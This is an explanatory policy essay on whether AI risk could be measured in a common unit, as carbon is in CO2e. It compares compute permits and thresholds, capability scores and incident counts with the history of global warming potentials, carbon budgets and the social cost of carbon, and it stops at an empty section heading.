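# Can AI risk be counted in a common unit, as climate policy counts carbon?

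## Why do people want a carbon-style unit for AI risk?

Climate policy counts many gases in one unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e). The CO2e of a given mass of gas is the mass of carbon dioxide that would have the same effect on the climate. Governments set targets in this unit, companies report in it, and power stations trade permits in it. AI policy has no such unit, or common currency of risk. The risks attributed to AI range from biased hiring and automated fraud to cyberattacks and the loss of human control over very capable systems. Without a common unit, a regulator has no agreed way to state the size of one of these risks, add it to another, or decide how much of one to accept in exchange for less of the other.

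Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who works on the economics of AI governance, makes the plainest case for a unit based on computing power in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. He starts from the carbon market that the European Union launched in 2005, which capped total emissions and let polluters trade permits. The EU issued too many permits at first, and the price crashed. Regulators then tightened the cap, and emissions under the scheme have since fallen by roughly 47%, though Christoph does not separate the cap's effect from that of recession or cheaper renewable power. He argues that carbon markets worked because they had found "a measurable metric", and that AI has an even better one in compute, the computation used to build and run models. Cloud providers already meter, log and bill for compute by the GPU-hour (one hour's use of one specialised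 chip), whereas judging what a model can do involves opinion. He therefore proposes that regulators issue tradable compute permits for the largest training runs, weighted by risk.

He also grants the main objection, that "compute is not harm." A tonne of carbon dioxide isn't harm either, but climate scientists can say roughly how much warming it causes, while nobody can yet say how much risk a given quantity of compute causes.

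The subject here is the risk that AI systems pose, not the greenhouse gases that data centres emit. The two are easy to confuse because some proposals use carbon-style markets for environmental ends. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), for instance, describes a market in computing allowances meant to reward efficient companies and reduce environmental harm.

Some of the people who want a number for AI risk want to slow AI development. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop tools for pacing the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day. To set a pace, a government needs a unit to measure it in. *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, offers several options. Companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on openly published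 safety research, while the government tracks the effect on a capability index. Or each company might have to keep the existential risk it creates below, say, 1% a month. The group likes the compute shares because auditors can verify them, but calls them imperfect proxies for risk. It would prefer the monthly ceiling because it is much closer to what matters, although it depends on the subjective judgement of risk assessors.

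Others want a number so that outsiders can compare companies. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece, complains that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model warrants extra caution, but share no common benchmark. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, coded the public documents of 200 very large companies and estimated that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest do not publicly acknowledge any AI risk. They point out that climate reporting also began with inconsistent voluntary statements, followed by a common framework in 2017 and later by mandatory standards. They cite a study by Downar and colleagues, which found that British listed companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers once they had to report them.

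A duty to report seems to have changed what those companies did, which is an encouraging precedent, but they were reporting a quantity. For AI, Saeri and colleagues could record only whether a company mentions each of 24 risks, not how large its share of each risk is.

### What could be counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that rate, about 53,000 of these chips would take a week to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold in EU law. Inference compute is the computation used to run the model after training, when it answers questions or carries out tasks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the capabilities and risks of AI systems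 increasingly come from inference compute and the software around a model, as well as from the model itself.

A capability score is a number that summarises what a model can do. It may be the share of questions the model answers correctly on a standard test (a benchmark), or an index that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI. It may also be a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

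An incident count adds up recorded events in which an AI system did harm or came close to it. Turning that count into a rate requires knowing how much the systems were used. Road regulators can calculate crashes per million miles driven, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, but in nearly every other field of AI nobody knows the amount of use. The last candidate is estimated harm, a forecast of how likely a given kind of damage is and how bad it would be.

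Compute and capability scores are cause-side indicators. They measure what may produce harm, and a regulator can obtain them before any harm occurs. Incidents, financial losses and deaths are outcome-side indicators, which record harm or near-harm that has already happened. Estimated harm is a prediction of outcomes, based mostly on cause-side evidence. Relying on outcome-side indicators has two problems, even though outcomes are what people care about. The AI Futures Project points out that assessment after the fact is useless where a single failure would be irreversible. Saeri and colleagues note that AI systems change so fast that the frequency and severity of past incidents are a poor guide to future harm.

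Climate policy also measures causes, since it counts emissions rather than floods. But any measure of causes is a proxy, used because it is easier to measure than the quantity that matters. Heim and Koessler explain that training compute correlates with a model's loss (its error on the data used to train or test it), loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk. Because each correlation is imperfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk", though they still favour using it for limited purposes.

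### Four jobs for a number

Whether a crude proxy is good enough depends on how it is used. Heim and Koessler suggest a sensible rule that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final the duties attached to it should be. Extending that rule suggests four ways a number could be used in AI policy, each more demanding than the last: to trigger scrutiny, rank systems, set a cap, or price harm.

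Take three models, A, B and C, and suppose some measure of danger gives them 10, 20 and 40.

A regulator who wants a trigger for safety evaluations can order one for any model above 15, so B and C are tested. If B proves harmless, its developer has lost only some time and money. The number only has to put most of the dangerous models above the threshold. Training compute is already used this way. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, though its developer may try to show that it does not.

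Now suppose the regulator has inspectors for only one model and wants to send them to the riskiest. The scores must rank all the models correctly, but the distances between scores still don't matter. Replacing the scores with the ranks 1, 2 and 3 would send the inspectors to the same model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) comes close to this second use when it suggests that courts and regulators could treat compute as an indicator of how much risk a system poses.

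The distances between scores matter a great deal for a cap. Suppose the models in use may total no more than 60. B and C together just fit, and so would six models like A. On the relabelled scale, B and C total 5 and the six total 6, so a cap set to just admit B and C would exclude the six. The two scales rank the models identically, but a cap can allow different combinations on each. A cap therefore needs a measure whose values can be meaningfully added and whose units represent the same danger wherever they occur. Christoph has risk-adjusted compute in mind for this role, which is very different from the trigger the EU uses.

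Pricing harm means charging a developer for the damage each unit can be expected to do. If a unit stands for €1 million of expected harm, A's developer owes €10 million; if it stands for €50 million, the bill is €500 million. A regulator can hold a total steady without knowing which is right but cannot set the charge. (A permit market produces a price as well, but that price reflects how scarce the regulator has made the permits.)

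Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, mentions that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs should fund safety research. Gan's model measures danger as a hazard, the monthly probability of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. In one scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research cuts the overall probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Gan says the 75% is a judgement fed into the model, so a charge based on such a figure could be no more reliable than that judgement.

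### Six conditions for a unit

A unit would have to meet six conditions to do all four jobs. Carbon meets some of them only partly, but governments have built markets and targets on it, so a unit for AI risk could fall somewhat short and still be useful.

1. It can be measured and verified. A regulator can put a meter on a chimney, but much of the rest of carbon accounting is estimation. Many data-centre operators have not reported emissions at all, according to an expert in Marketplace's *How much is AI contributing to climate change?* (2026), and technology companies that do report rarely if ever give AI a line of its own. With compute, the total is the easier part and its use the harder one. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would have companies log every workload in GPU-hours for auditors to check. They concede that their basic method could not reliably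 verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat, and think that extra measures could hold the error to about 6%.

2. It can be attributed to an actor. Carbon is shaky here as well. A federal appeals court recently ruled against California's plan to make companies report emissions along their supply chains, Marketplace reports, and *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* finds that choices about what to include can shift the reported emissions of a single AI request by an order of magnitude. AI risk has the same trouble. Saeri and colleagues imagine a hospital whose skin-cancer model is less accurate on darker skin. The hospital decided how to use the model and the developer decided how to train it, so somebody would have to divide the harm between them.

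3. Quantities add up. Two tonnes and three tonnes make five, and FLOP behave the same way. Capability scores don't: two models that each get 70% on a test do not amount to one that gets 140%.

4. A unit is fungible, meaning that it does the same harm wherever and by whomever it is produced. Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere, so a tonne from Poland warms the planet as much as a tonne from Peru, although the rate for converting other gases into carbon dioxide is open to dispute. With compute the word can mislead. Anthropic, in a filing that Gan quotes, calls its compute "a single, fungible pool", because it can direct that compute to research, model development or customers as it likes. For risk this is exactly the difficulty, since the same GPU-hour might go on a homework question or on training a more dangerous model. Christoph would scale each developer's permits by a risk multiplier,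 which amounts to accepting that raw compute fails this condition.

5. A known relation ties it to harm. Carbon has one in the link between total emissions and warming. Where AI lacks one, people sometimes assume it. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a minor forum post, supposes that every five points on the capability index double the danger, and admits that this is "heavily simplified and inaccurate". The post sets an AI attack that cost $3–6 billion, at a time when the best public model scored 169, beside a nuclear disaster that cost $700 billion. The gap is seven to eight doublings, or 35 to 40 points, which is apparently where the 205 comes from. Had a doubling taken ten points, the same reasoning would have landed near 240.

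6. It survives being made a target. Once money or legal duties depend on a number, people have a reason to work on the number itself. Carbon markets have had their questionable offsets, credits for emission cuts elsewhere that may never have happened, and Christoph expects that some developers would split up training runs to stay under a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler think compute holds up better than test scores do. A developer can make a model underperform on a test, whereas training it with less compute generally produces a weaker model. That protection holds for a given training method, and better methods steadily reduce the compute needed to reach the same capability.

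## How was the tonne of CO2 equivalent made, and what ties it to warming?

The tonne of CO2e rests on two pieces of science that people often confuse. One is an exchange rate that converts a tonne of methane or nitrous oxide into tonnes of CO2, which a market in permits for several gases needs. The other is the relation between the total CO2 people have emitted and how far the planet has warmed, which a limit on total emissions needs. The relation to warming is much more solid because it is set by physics, whereas governments can change the exchange rate by choosing a different time horizon, as New York State did in May 2026.

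### The exchange rate between gases

The exchange rate is the global warming potential (GWP). It is the heat that one kilogram of a gas traps over a chosen number of years, divided by the heat that one kilogram of CO2 traps over the same years. The standard definition appears in the IPCC's *Global Warming Potentials and Other Metrics for Comparing Different Emissions* (2007). (The IPCC, or Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, is the UN body that assesses climate science.) In slightly simplified notation it reads:

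GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ a·C(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ a′·C′(t) dt

Letters without a prime refer to the gas in question, and primed letters refer to CO2. H is the time horizon in years. C(t) is the amount of the original kilogram still in the air t years after its release. The radiative efficiency, a, is the extra heating caused by each additional kilogram in the air. Multiplying a by C(t) gives the radiative forcing at time t, which is the change in the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it gives off. The integral adds up the forcing from release to year H. The units above and below the division sign are the same, so they cancel. CO2 always has a GWP of exactly 1 because the formula compares it with itself.

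Methane shows why H matters. While it lasts, a kilogram of methane traps far more heat than a kilogram of CO2, but its average lifetime in the air is only about 12 years, while CO2 lingers for centuries. If methane decays at a constant proportional rate, about 81% of its total heating falls within the first 20 years. Stretching the horizon from 20 years to 100 therefore adds just under a quarter to methane's side of the fraction but more than triples CO2's side, since most of CO2's heating comes later. In the IPCC's 2021 values for methane from fossil sources, the ratio falls from about 83 over 20 years to about 30 over 100.

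Suppose a pipeline leaks 1,000 tonnes of methane and a cement works emits 50,000 tonnes of CO2. The leak counts as 83,000 tonnes of CO2e over 20 years, but only 30,000 over 100 years. A regulator with one inspector would therefore send her to the pipeline if he used the 20-year horizon and to the cement works if he used the 100-year one. In a permit market, fixing the leak would free enough permits to cover the cement works with 33,000 to spare over 20 years, but would leave it 20,000 short over 100 years.

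In this example, the choice of horizon matters more than the uncertainty in methane's 100-year value. Collins and Frame (2021), in *Emission metrics in WG I Physical Science Basis*, a presentation of the IPCC's latest findings, put that uncertainty at plus or minus 11, so the leak might count as anything from about 19,000 to 41,000 tonnes. Even the top of that range is below 50,000, so better measurement wouldn't settle which site is worse.

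### Why a hundred years?

The 2007 IPCC chapter describes a more natural measure of an emission's effect than the heat it traps over a century. This measure would take the extra damage the emission causes at each future moment, multiply it by a weight for how much that moment matters, and add up the results. Calculating it requires the weights, a baseline path for everyone else's emissions, a function that converts climate change into damage, and regional forecasts of temperature, rain and wind. Scientists had no agreed version of any of these, so they developed the GWP, a simpler and purely physical index, which the IPCC published in 1990.

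The formula makes large simplifications. It substitutes global average radiative forcing for damage, and gives full weight to every year up to the time horizon and none to later years. It considers a single one-kilogram pulse, although real sources keep emitting. It also assumes that all kinds of forcing have the same effect on the climate and that the background atmosphere keeps its current composition. Critics have attacked each of these choices. The IPCC answered that choosing a damage function and choosing weights "both involve value judgements", and that until people agree on them, nobody can objectively assess how much the simplifications matter.

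The weighting looks the hardest to defend. With a 100-year horizon, heating in year 99 counts as much as heating tomorrow, and heating in year 101 doesn't count at all. It is difficult to think of a moral outlook that would produce that rule, but a horizon spares negotiators from agreeing on one, which may be a good part of its appeal.

Governments adopted the 100-year GWP in 1997 for the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that gave industrialised countries their first binding emission limits. They chose the values from the IPCC's second assessment report, in which a tonne of methane counted as 21 tonnes of CO2. Scientists kept revising the values. Offset Guide (2019) lists methane's 100-year value in four successive reports as 21, 23, 25 and 28. The value for HFC-23, an industrial gas, went from 11,700 to 12,000, then up to 14,800, then down to 12,400.

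Treaty accounting did not follow every revision. The old values stayed in force until a UN meeting in Warsaw in 2013, when governments adopted the figures from the IPCC's 2007 report, including 25 for methane. The Kigali Amendment, an agreement to phase down a family of refrigerant gases, also uses the 2007 figures. Freezing the values meant knowingly using outdated numbers, but updating them with every report would have been worse for people running a treaty, because it would have changed the meaning of every target or permit written in tonnes of CO2e.

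Revisions can largely cancel out, leaving the published value almost unchanged. Collins and Frame break down the change in methane's value between the 2013 and 2021 reports. New calculations of how methane absorbs radiation would have raised it from about 29 to 35, but other corrections, including revised chemistry and a revised lifetime, brought it back to about 28. All of these shifts were within the range of uncertainty.

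Social scientists use the word "commensuration" for the process of turning different qualities into a common metric (Dalsgaard, 2013). *The commensurability of carbon* points out that the "carbon" unit now covers gases that contain no carbon (Dalsgaard, 2013). *Making things the same*, a sociological study of carbon markets, treats the equivalence of gases as something people had to bring about (MacKenzie, 2009). It also examines how accountants struggled to find a standard way of recording emission rights in company books. On this view, the tonne of CO2e is partly a discovery about the atmosphere and partly an institution maintained by tables, rules and professional habits.

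The London Review of Books' *The Political Economy of Carbon Trading* describes how, in the early years of the EU's carbon market, Edinburgh University used the gas meters in its boiler houses to work out its emissions as well as its bills. Operators calculated their CO2 emissions instead of measuring them directly, multiplying the gas, coal or oil they had burned by a standard factor for that fuel. A company burning coal with an unusually high carbon content could use the standard factor to understate its emissions by perhaps 2%.

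Meanwhile, factories in China were producing HFC-23 as a by-product of making refrigerant. An IPCC table listed it as about 12,000 times as potent as CO2, kilogram for kilogram, so a factory that stopped one tonne of it from escaping could earn credits for roughly 12,000 tonnes of CO2. Through the Kyoto system, Edinburgh could in principle use those credits to cover emissions from its boilers. Fifteen big projects of this kind accounted for almost a third of all the credits then in preparation, and some of them became notorious as a way to make money from the rules.

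The 2007 chapter still recommended the GWP as the metric for long-lived gases. It argued that reducing several gases under an imperfect exchange rate was very likely to have advantages over a policy that dealt only with CO2. By 2021 the IPCC had become more cautious. Its report, as Collins and Frame quote it, "does not recommend the use of any specific emissions metric", because the best metric depends on the policy's goal and context.

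### New York tries both horizons

New York's 2019 climate law was unusual in comparing gases' warming over 20 years. The law firm BCLP's summary, *New York State Amends the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act*, quotes the original text, which defined CO2e by a gas's warming impact over "an integrated twenty-year time frame after emission." On 26 May 2026 the state changed the period to 100 years. A tonne of methane had counted as 84 tonnes of CO2 and will now count as 27.9 if officials use the latest IPCC figures.

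Columbia Law School's *Unpacking New York State’s Rollback of its Landmark Climate Law* (2026) shows how much an emissions total can depend on accounting rules. New York's 2023 emissions were 354 million tonnes of CO2e under the original rules, but 191 million tonnes under the UN's conventional accounting, which the new rules resemble but don't quite match. The change in accounting alone lowers the total by 46%. It also raises the state's measured reduction since 1990 from 14.8% to 24%. The law's original goal was a 40% cut by 2030, so New York had achieved either 37% or 60% of that cut, depending on the accounting.

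The time horizon explains only part of the difference. Legislators also stopped counting out-of-state emissions from extracting and transporting the fossil fuels New York imports. According to Columbia Law School, this exclusion matters even more than the horizon for natural gas. At a New York State Bar Association event that S&P Global covered, gas industry representatives said they had no doubt the new horizon would help them.

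There are reasonable grounds for either horizon, though nearly everybody else uses 100 years. It makes sense to count methane heavily if you are worried about how hot the 2040s will be, but someone thinking about the climate in 2150 should worry more about CO2, because today's methane will be long gone by then. New York's experience shows that lawmakers can change what a unit measures while keeping its name, and that industries notice which version suits them.

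### The argument over GWP*

The GWP has a flaw in how it handles methane, whatever time horizon is chosen. If a herd of cattle stays the same size for decades, its methane eventually breaks down about as fast as the cows produce it, so the amount in the air levels off and the herd adds little further warming. A power station that burns the same amount of coal every year keeps adding to the CO2 already in the air, and the warming keeps growing. The 100-year GWP treats both alike. According to the IPCC, it overstates the effect of constant methane emissions on temperature by a factor of three to four, and understates the effect of a new methane source by a factor of four to five over its first 20 years.

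Allen, Shine and colleagues tried to correct this in *A solution to the misrepresentations of CO2-equivalent emissions of short-lived climate pollutants*. Their approach, called GWP* ("GWP star"), bases the count mainly on whether methane emissions are rising or falling. Collins and Frame give the weights. Under the ordinary 100-year GWP, a new source of one tonne of methane a year counts as 27 tonnes of CO2 every year. Under GWP*, it counts as 108 tonnes a year for the first 20 years and 6.75 tonnes a year after that. Over a century both methods give the same total, 2,700 tonnes, but GWP* puts most of it in the first 20 years, when a new source does most to raise the temperature.

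The disagreement begins when people apply GWP* to particular farms and countries. Suppose an old farm emitted 1,000 tonnes of methane a year 20 years ago and emits 940 now. The ordinary method counts its current methane as 25,380 tonnes of CO2e a year. Using the weights above, GWP* counts 6,345 tonnes for the methane the farm still emits and deducts 6,075 for the 60-tonne reduction, leaving 270. A new farm that emits just 60 tonnes of methane a year counts as 6,480. The new farm emits about a sixteenth as much methane as the old one, but its GWP* total is 24 times as large.

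This is roughly correct as a statement about *additional* warming. The old herd roughly maintains the warming it has already caused, while the new herd adds more. For *Q&A*, an article on the climate website Carbon Brief, Dwyer (2025) interviewed researchers on both sides and found little disagreement about the science. Joeri Rogelj of Imperial College London, who has criticised how people use GWP*, told her that it is a good way to convert methane emissions over time into CO2 emissions with the same warming effect. He worries that a country starting with very high methane emissions can earn credit for minor cuts unless the rules account for that starting level.

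Other critics object to the phrase "no additional warming", which supporters use for methane emissions that fall by about 3% a decade. Caspar Donnison of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory called it "absolutely misleading", because a cattle herd with such emissions still sustains the warming it has caused, and a much smaller herd would let the temperature come down. Myles Allen, one of the scientists behind GWP*, replied that people are generally content to call a country climate-neutral once it stops emitting CO2, even if it grew rich by burning coal and the warming from that coal remains. He argued that a slowly declining source of methane is in exactly the same position in terms of temperature.

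I think Allen's comparison is a strong one, but it also points to what the dispute is really about.

 It is about who should answer for warming that has already happened, and a formula for converting gases cannot decide that.

The argument over GWP* also involves economic interests. Frank Mitloehner of the University of California, Davis, a prominent advocate of GWP*, says it doesn't give farmers a free pass, because any increase in methane looks much worse under it. The New York Times reported in 2022 that his research centre gets almost all its funding from industry donations. He says he receives both public and private money. In 2025, a group of 26 climate scientists signed an open letter criticising New Zealand's proposed methane targets, and The Irish Times reported their complaint under the headline *Scientists accuse Ireland and New Zealand of using accounting trick* (2025). New Zealand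 went ahead that October, lowering its goal for cutting livestock methane by 2050 from 24–47% to 14–24%, in line with a "no additional warming" approach.

The dispute continues. University College Cork's *Scientist statement on misuse of new approaches to methane* (2026) reports that 42 scientists and other academics warned in May against using GWP* and similar ideas to justify weaker targets. The scientists estimate that Ireland could emit an extra 9 million tons of CO2e if it used the method in its carbon budget for 2031 to 2035, according to Inside Climate News' *Top Climate Scientists Accuse the Livestock Industry of Pushing Fuzzy Math*.

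Governments negotiated existing climate targets with the 100-year GWP in mind, and Rogelj says that switching metrics would change the targets' meaning entirely. Net zero is the clearest case. Collins and Frame explain that if the world reaches net zero greenhouse gases as measured by the 100-year GWP, temperatures should slowly fall, provided countries cut methane less deeply than CO2. If it reaches net zero under GWP*, temperatures roughly level off.

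### From tonnes to degrees

Carbon accounting is much firmer when it covers only CO2. The warming CO2 causes is nearly proportional to the total amount people have ever emitted. Scientists call this ratio the transient climate response to cumulative CO2 emissions, or TCRE. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C.

The relation is close to a straight line because several effects happen to offset each other fairly well. Each additional tonne of CO2 in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, because the gas already there absorbs much of the radiation at the relevant wavelengths. But as emissions accumulate, the oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of each new tonne, so more of it stays in the air. The oceans' slow response to heat is also part of this balance.

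A carbon budget is possible because warming rises roughly in proportion to the total CO2 emitted so far. An extra 100 billion tonnes adds about 0.045°C whether it is emitted in the 1990s or the 2030s, and whether it comes from steelworks or cars. A government can therefore start with a temperature limit, work out the total that fits under it, and divide that total between years and industries. If warming rose much more steeply as the total grew, the effect of one country's tonne would depend on how much everyone else had already emitted. Equal shares would then cause different amounts of warming, and somebody would have to keep recalculating them.

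If every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 warms the planet by 0.45 degrees, a tenth of a degree of warming takes about 220 billion tonnes. The likely range for warming per tonne puts that figure between about 160 billion and 370 billion tonnes. So even the best-established link in climate policy is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, use the same reasoning to estimate how much CO2 the world can still emit with an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Human-caused warming averaged 1.24°C over the decade from 2016 to 2025, and they expect emissions other than CO2 to add another 0.10°C. That leaves 0.16°C, which corresponds to about 360 billion tonnes of CO2 counted from the middle of the decade. They subtract the 213 billion tonnes people emitted between then and the end of 2025, and another 7 billion for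 feedbacks such as thawing permafrost. These rounded figures leave about 140 billion tonnes. The published estimate of 130 billion would last a little over three years at the current rate of 42 billion a year.

A budget this small is very sensitive to its inputs. The same calculation gives roughly 30 billion tonnes at one end of the likely range for TCRE and 370 billion at the other. The estimate has also shrunk by 370 billion tonnes since the IPCC's 2021 report, which counted from 2020. Emissions account for about 250 billion of that reduction. Most of the rest comes from better models of aerosols, tiny airborne particles that reflect sunlight and have offset some of the warming.

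The budget is also in tonnes of CO2, not the tonnes of CO2e that companies report and most national targets use. Collins and Frame note that when people combine gases with the standard GWP, the running total of CO2e is not necessarily proportional to future temperature, so the budget accounts for the other gases as a separate deduction in degrees. Forster and colleagues assume that the world will roughly halve its methane emissions between 2020 and 2050, among other cuts. Depending on how much the world actually cuts, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the amount remaining for 1.5°C.

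### From degrees to damage

To charge a polluter for the damage a tonne does, a government needs to know more than how much the tonne warms the planet. It needs the social cost of carbon, the value in money of all the damage, present and future, that one more tonne of CO2 causes. Economists estimate how much the extra tonne will warm the planet, then how much that warming will cost people in each future year, and then how much those future costs are worth today. This is essentially the fuller measure that the IPCC described and set aside, with damage counted in money, so it has all the difficulties that led scientists to the GWP in 1990.

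Estimating the cost of a given temperature is hard. Economists have to forecast how harvests, health and coastlines will respond in a world warmer than any they have data for, and how well people will adapt. More data would help with these forecasts, but it wouldn't help with the value judgments economists must also make, which are whether losing $1,000 counts the same for a poor farmer as for a rich one, and what a death or an extinct species is worth.

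The last step, converting future damage into today's money, most often dominates the result. The London Review of Books describes the fierce technical dispute that followed the Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change for the British Treasury. Its author, Nicholas Stern, had chosen a low discount rate, the annual percentage by which economists mark down future costs, and this made distant damage look very large in today's money. Damage of $1 million a hundred years from now is worth about $370,000 today at a discount rate of 1%, about $52,000 at 3%, and about $7,600 at 5%. Two economists could therefore agree on how much damage climate change will do and still differ almost fiftyfold on the present value of damage a century away, if one used a rate of 1% and the other 5%.

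People who favour a low discount rate say that someone's suffering shouldn't count for less just because they are born later. Those who favour a higher rate reply that future generations will probably be richer, and that money invested today could grow into more than enough to compensate them. Both arguments are reasonable, and people can't settle the disagreement with a climate model.

Governments can cap emissions without first pricing the harm. When the US Congress created a market for sulphur dioxide, the pollutant behind acid rain, in 1990, it settled on a reduction of ten million tons a year, which was roughly consistent with the science and easy to remember. Nobody tried to calculate the ideal reduction by weighing costs against benefits. The London Review of Books calls this fortunate, because cost-benefit studies of contentious issues tend to get stuck in arguments over quantities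 that people can only estimate. Climate negotiators similarly agreed on temperature limits and left scientists to work out the corresponding tonnes. Of the four jobs a number might do, carbon can therefore support a cap reasonably well, but a price for harm depends on judgements that people will keep disagreeing about.

The physical parts of the unit are how strongly each gas absorbs heat, how long it stays in the air, and how much the planet warms per tonne of CO2. Scientists are unsure of some of these values, but they can improve them by measurement. The 100-year horizon, the frozen GWP values, the rules about whose emissions count and the discount rate are conventions that governments could vote to change. Governments were able to agree on conventions because the gases already had a physical effect in common, the heat they trap, and they only had to decide how to add it up over time.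 Anyone designing a unit for AI risk would first have to find something measurable that a biased hiring system and an automated cyberattack have in common.

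## How well does training compute track what a model can do and the harm it might cause?

A biased hiring system and an automated cyberattack both rely on models trained with computing power, which gives them something measurable in common. Legislators in Brussels and California have already written training compute into law. Training compute also does well on the bookkeeping conditions for a unit, because people can count operations, add them up and say whose they are. It is much less clear how well a regulator can judge danger from the total.

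### Counting the operations

For a language model, the usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 is well above it. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), and the formula implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. The two models learn from almost the same amount of text, so nearly all the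 difference in compute comes from their size.

The other method calculates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their rated speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, works through one stage in which 16 chips, each rated at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, ran for 10,674 seconds at 30% of that speed, for a total of 1.15 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

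The achieved share is the uncertain part of the calculation. The Thomson developers estimated it separately for each stage of training their larger model and got a total of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 2.2 times what a flat 30% would have given. That total is so far below the EU's threshold that the difference hardly matters. But Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and if that figure were 2.2 times too high, GPT-4 would fall just under the threshold.

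People also disagree about which operations count as training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main run on a huge body of data. Fine-tuning, the more targeted training that follows, usually takes about 1% as much compute, and developers may repeat it many times for one model. The EU counts everything a developer does to improve the model before release, including generating artificial training data. Yet Heim and Koessler also cite research finding that improvements made after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model's capabilities can therefore change a lot while its counted compute rises only slightly.

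### Where the law draws the line

A developer whose general-purpose model passes the EU's threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against attack. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked, applied the same threshold nationally and a lower one of 10²³ FLOP to models trained mainly on biological data.

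The EU's compute threshold dates from 2023, and the AI Act requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that listed a review among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. In July, the EU amended the Act to postpone many duties for high-risk uses of AI, but it kept the original timetable for the rules on general-purpose models (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). In October, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still gave the threshold as 10²⁵.

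### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best measure currently available for deciding which general-purpose models deserve closer scrutiny. Their most important reason is that compute correlates with error, error with capability, and capability with risk. The first correlation rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's average error on text it hasn't seen falls along a fairly smooth curve as developers increase training compute. The last holds because more capable models are more useful to people who want to do harm, and because more people rely on them, so their failures can do more harm.

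Their other reasons are practical. Besides being hard to game, compute is a single number that a developer can easily work out. Companies have to budget for compute before training, so a regulator can require protection against theft while the model is still in development, without waiting for test results. Cloud providers can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or data. And because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and startups. Heim and Koessler put the chip rental for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at about $7 million in 2024, and for 10²⁶ at about $70 million.

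Some of these advantages are smaller in practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check the compute a company reports. The protection for small developers also weakens as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $7 million run would cost about $2.6 million three years later.

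Training compute tracks a model's average error more closely than it tracks what the model can do or the harm it might cause, which is why Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. A model's abilities can change suddenly even as its average error falls smoothly. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from marking that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. They may be right, but a nearly correct sum or piece of malicious code is often useless.

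How much risk a model's capabilities create depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, whether it helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well society copes when something goes wrong. For some harms, compute is almost irrelevant, because a company can discriminate against job applicants even with a very small model. Heim and Koessler therefore say that most AI rules should not depend on training compute at all.

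### Hooker's objection

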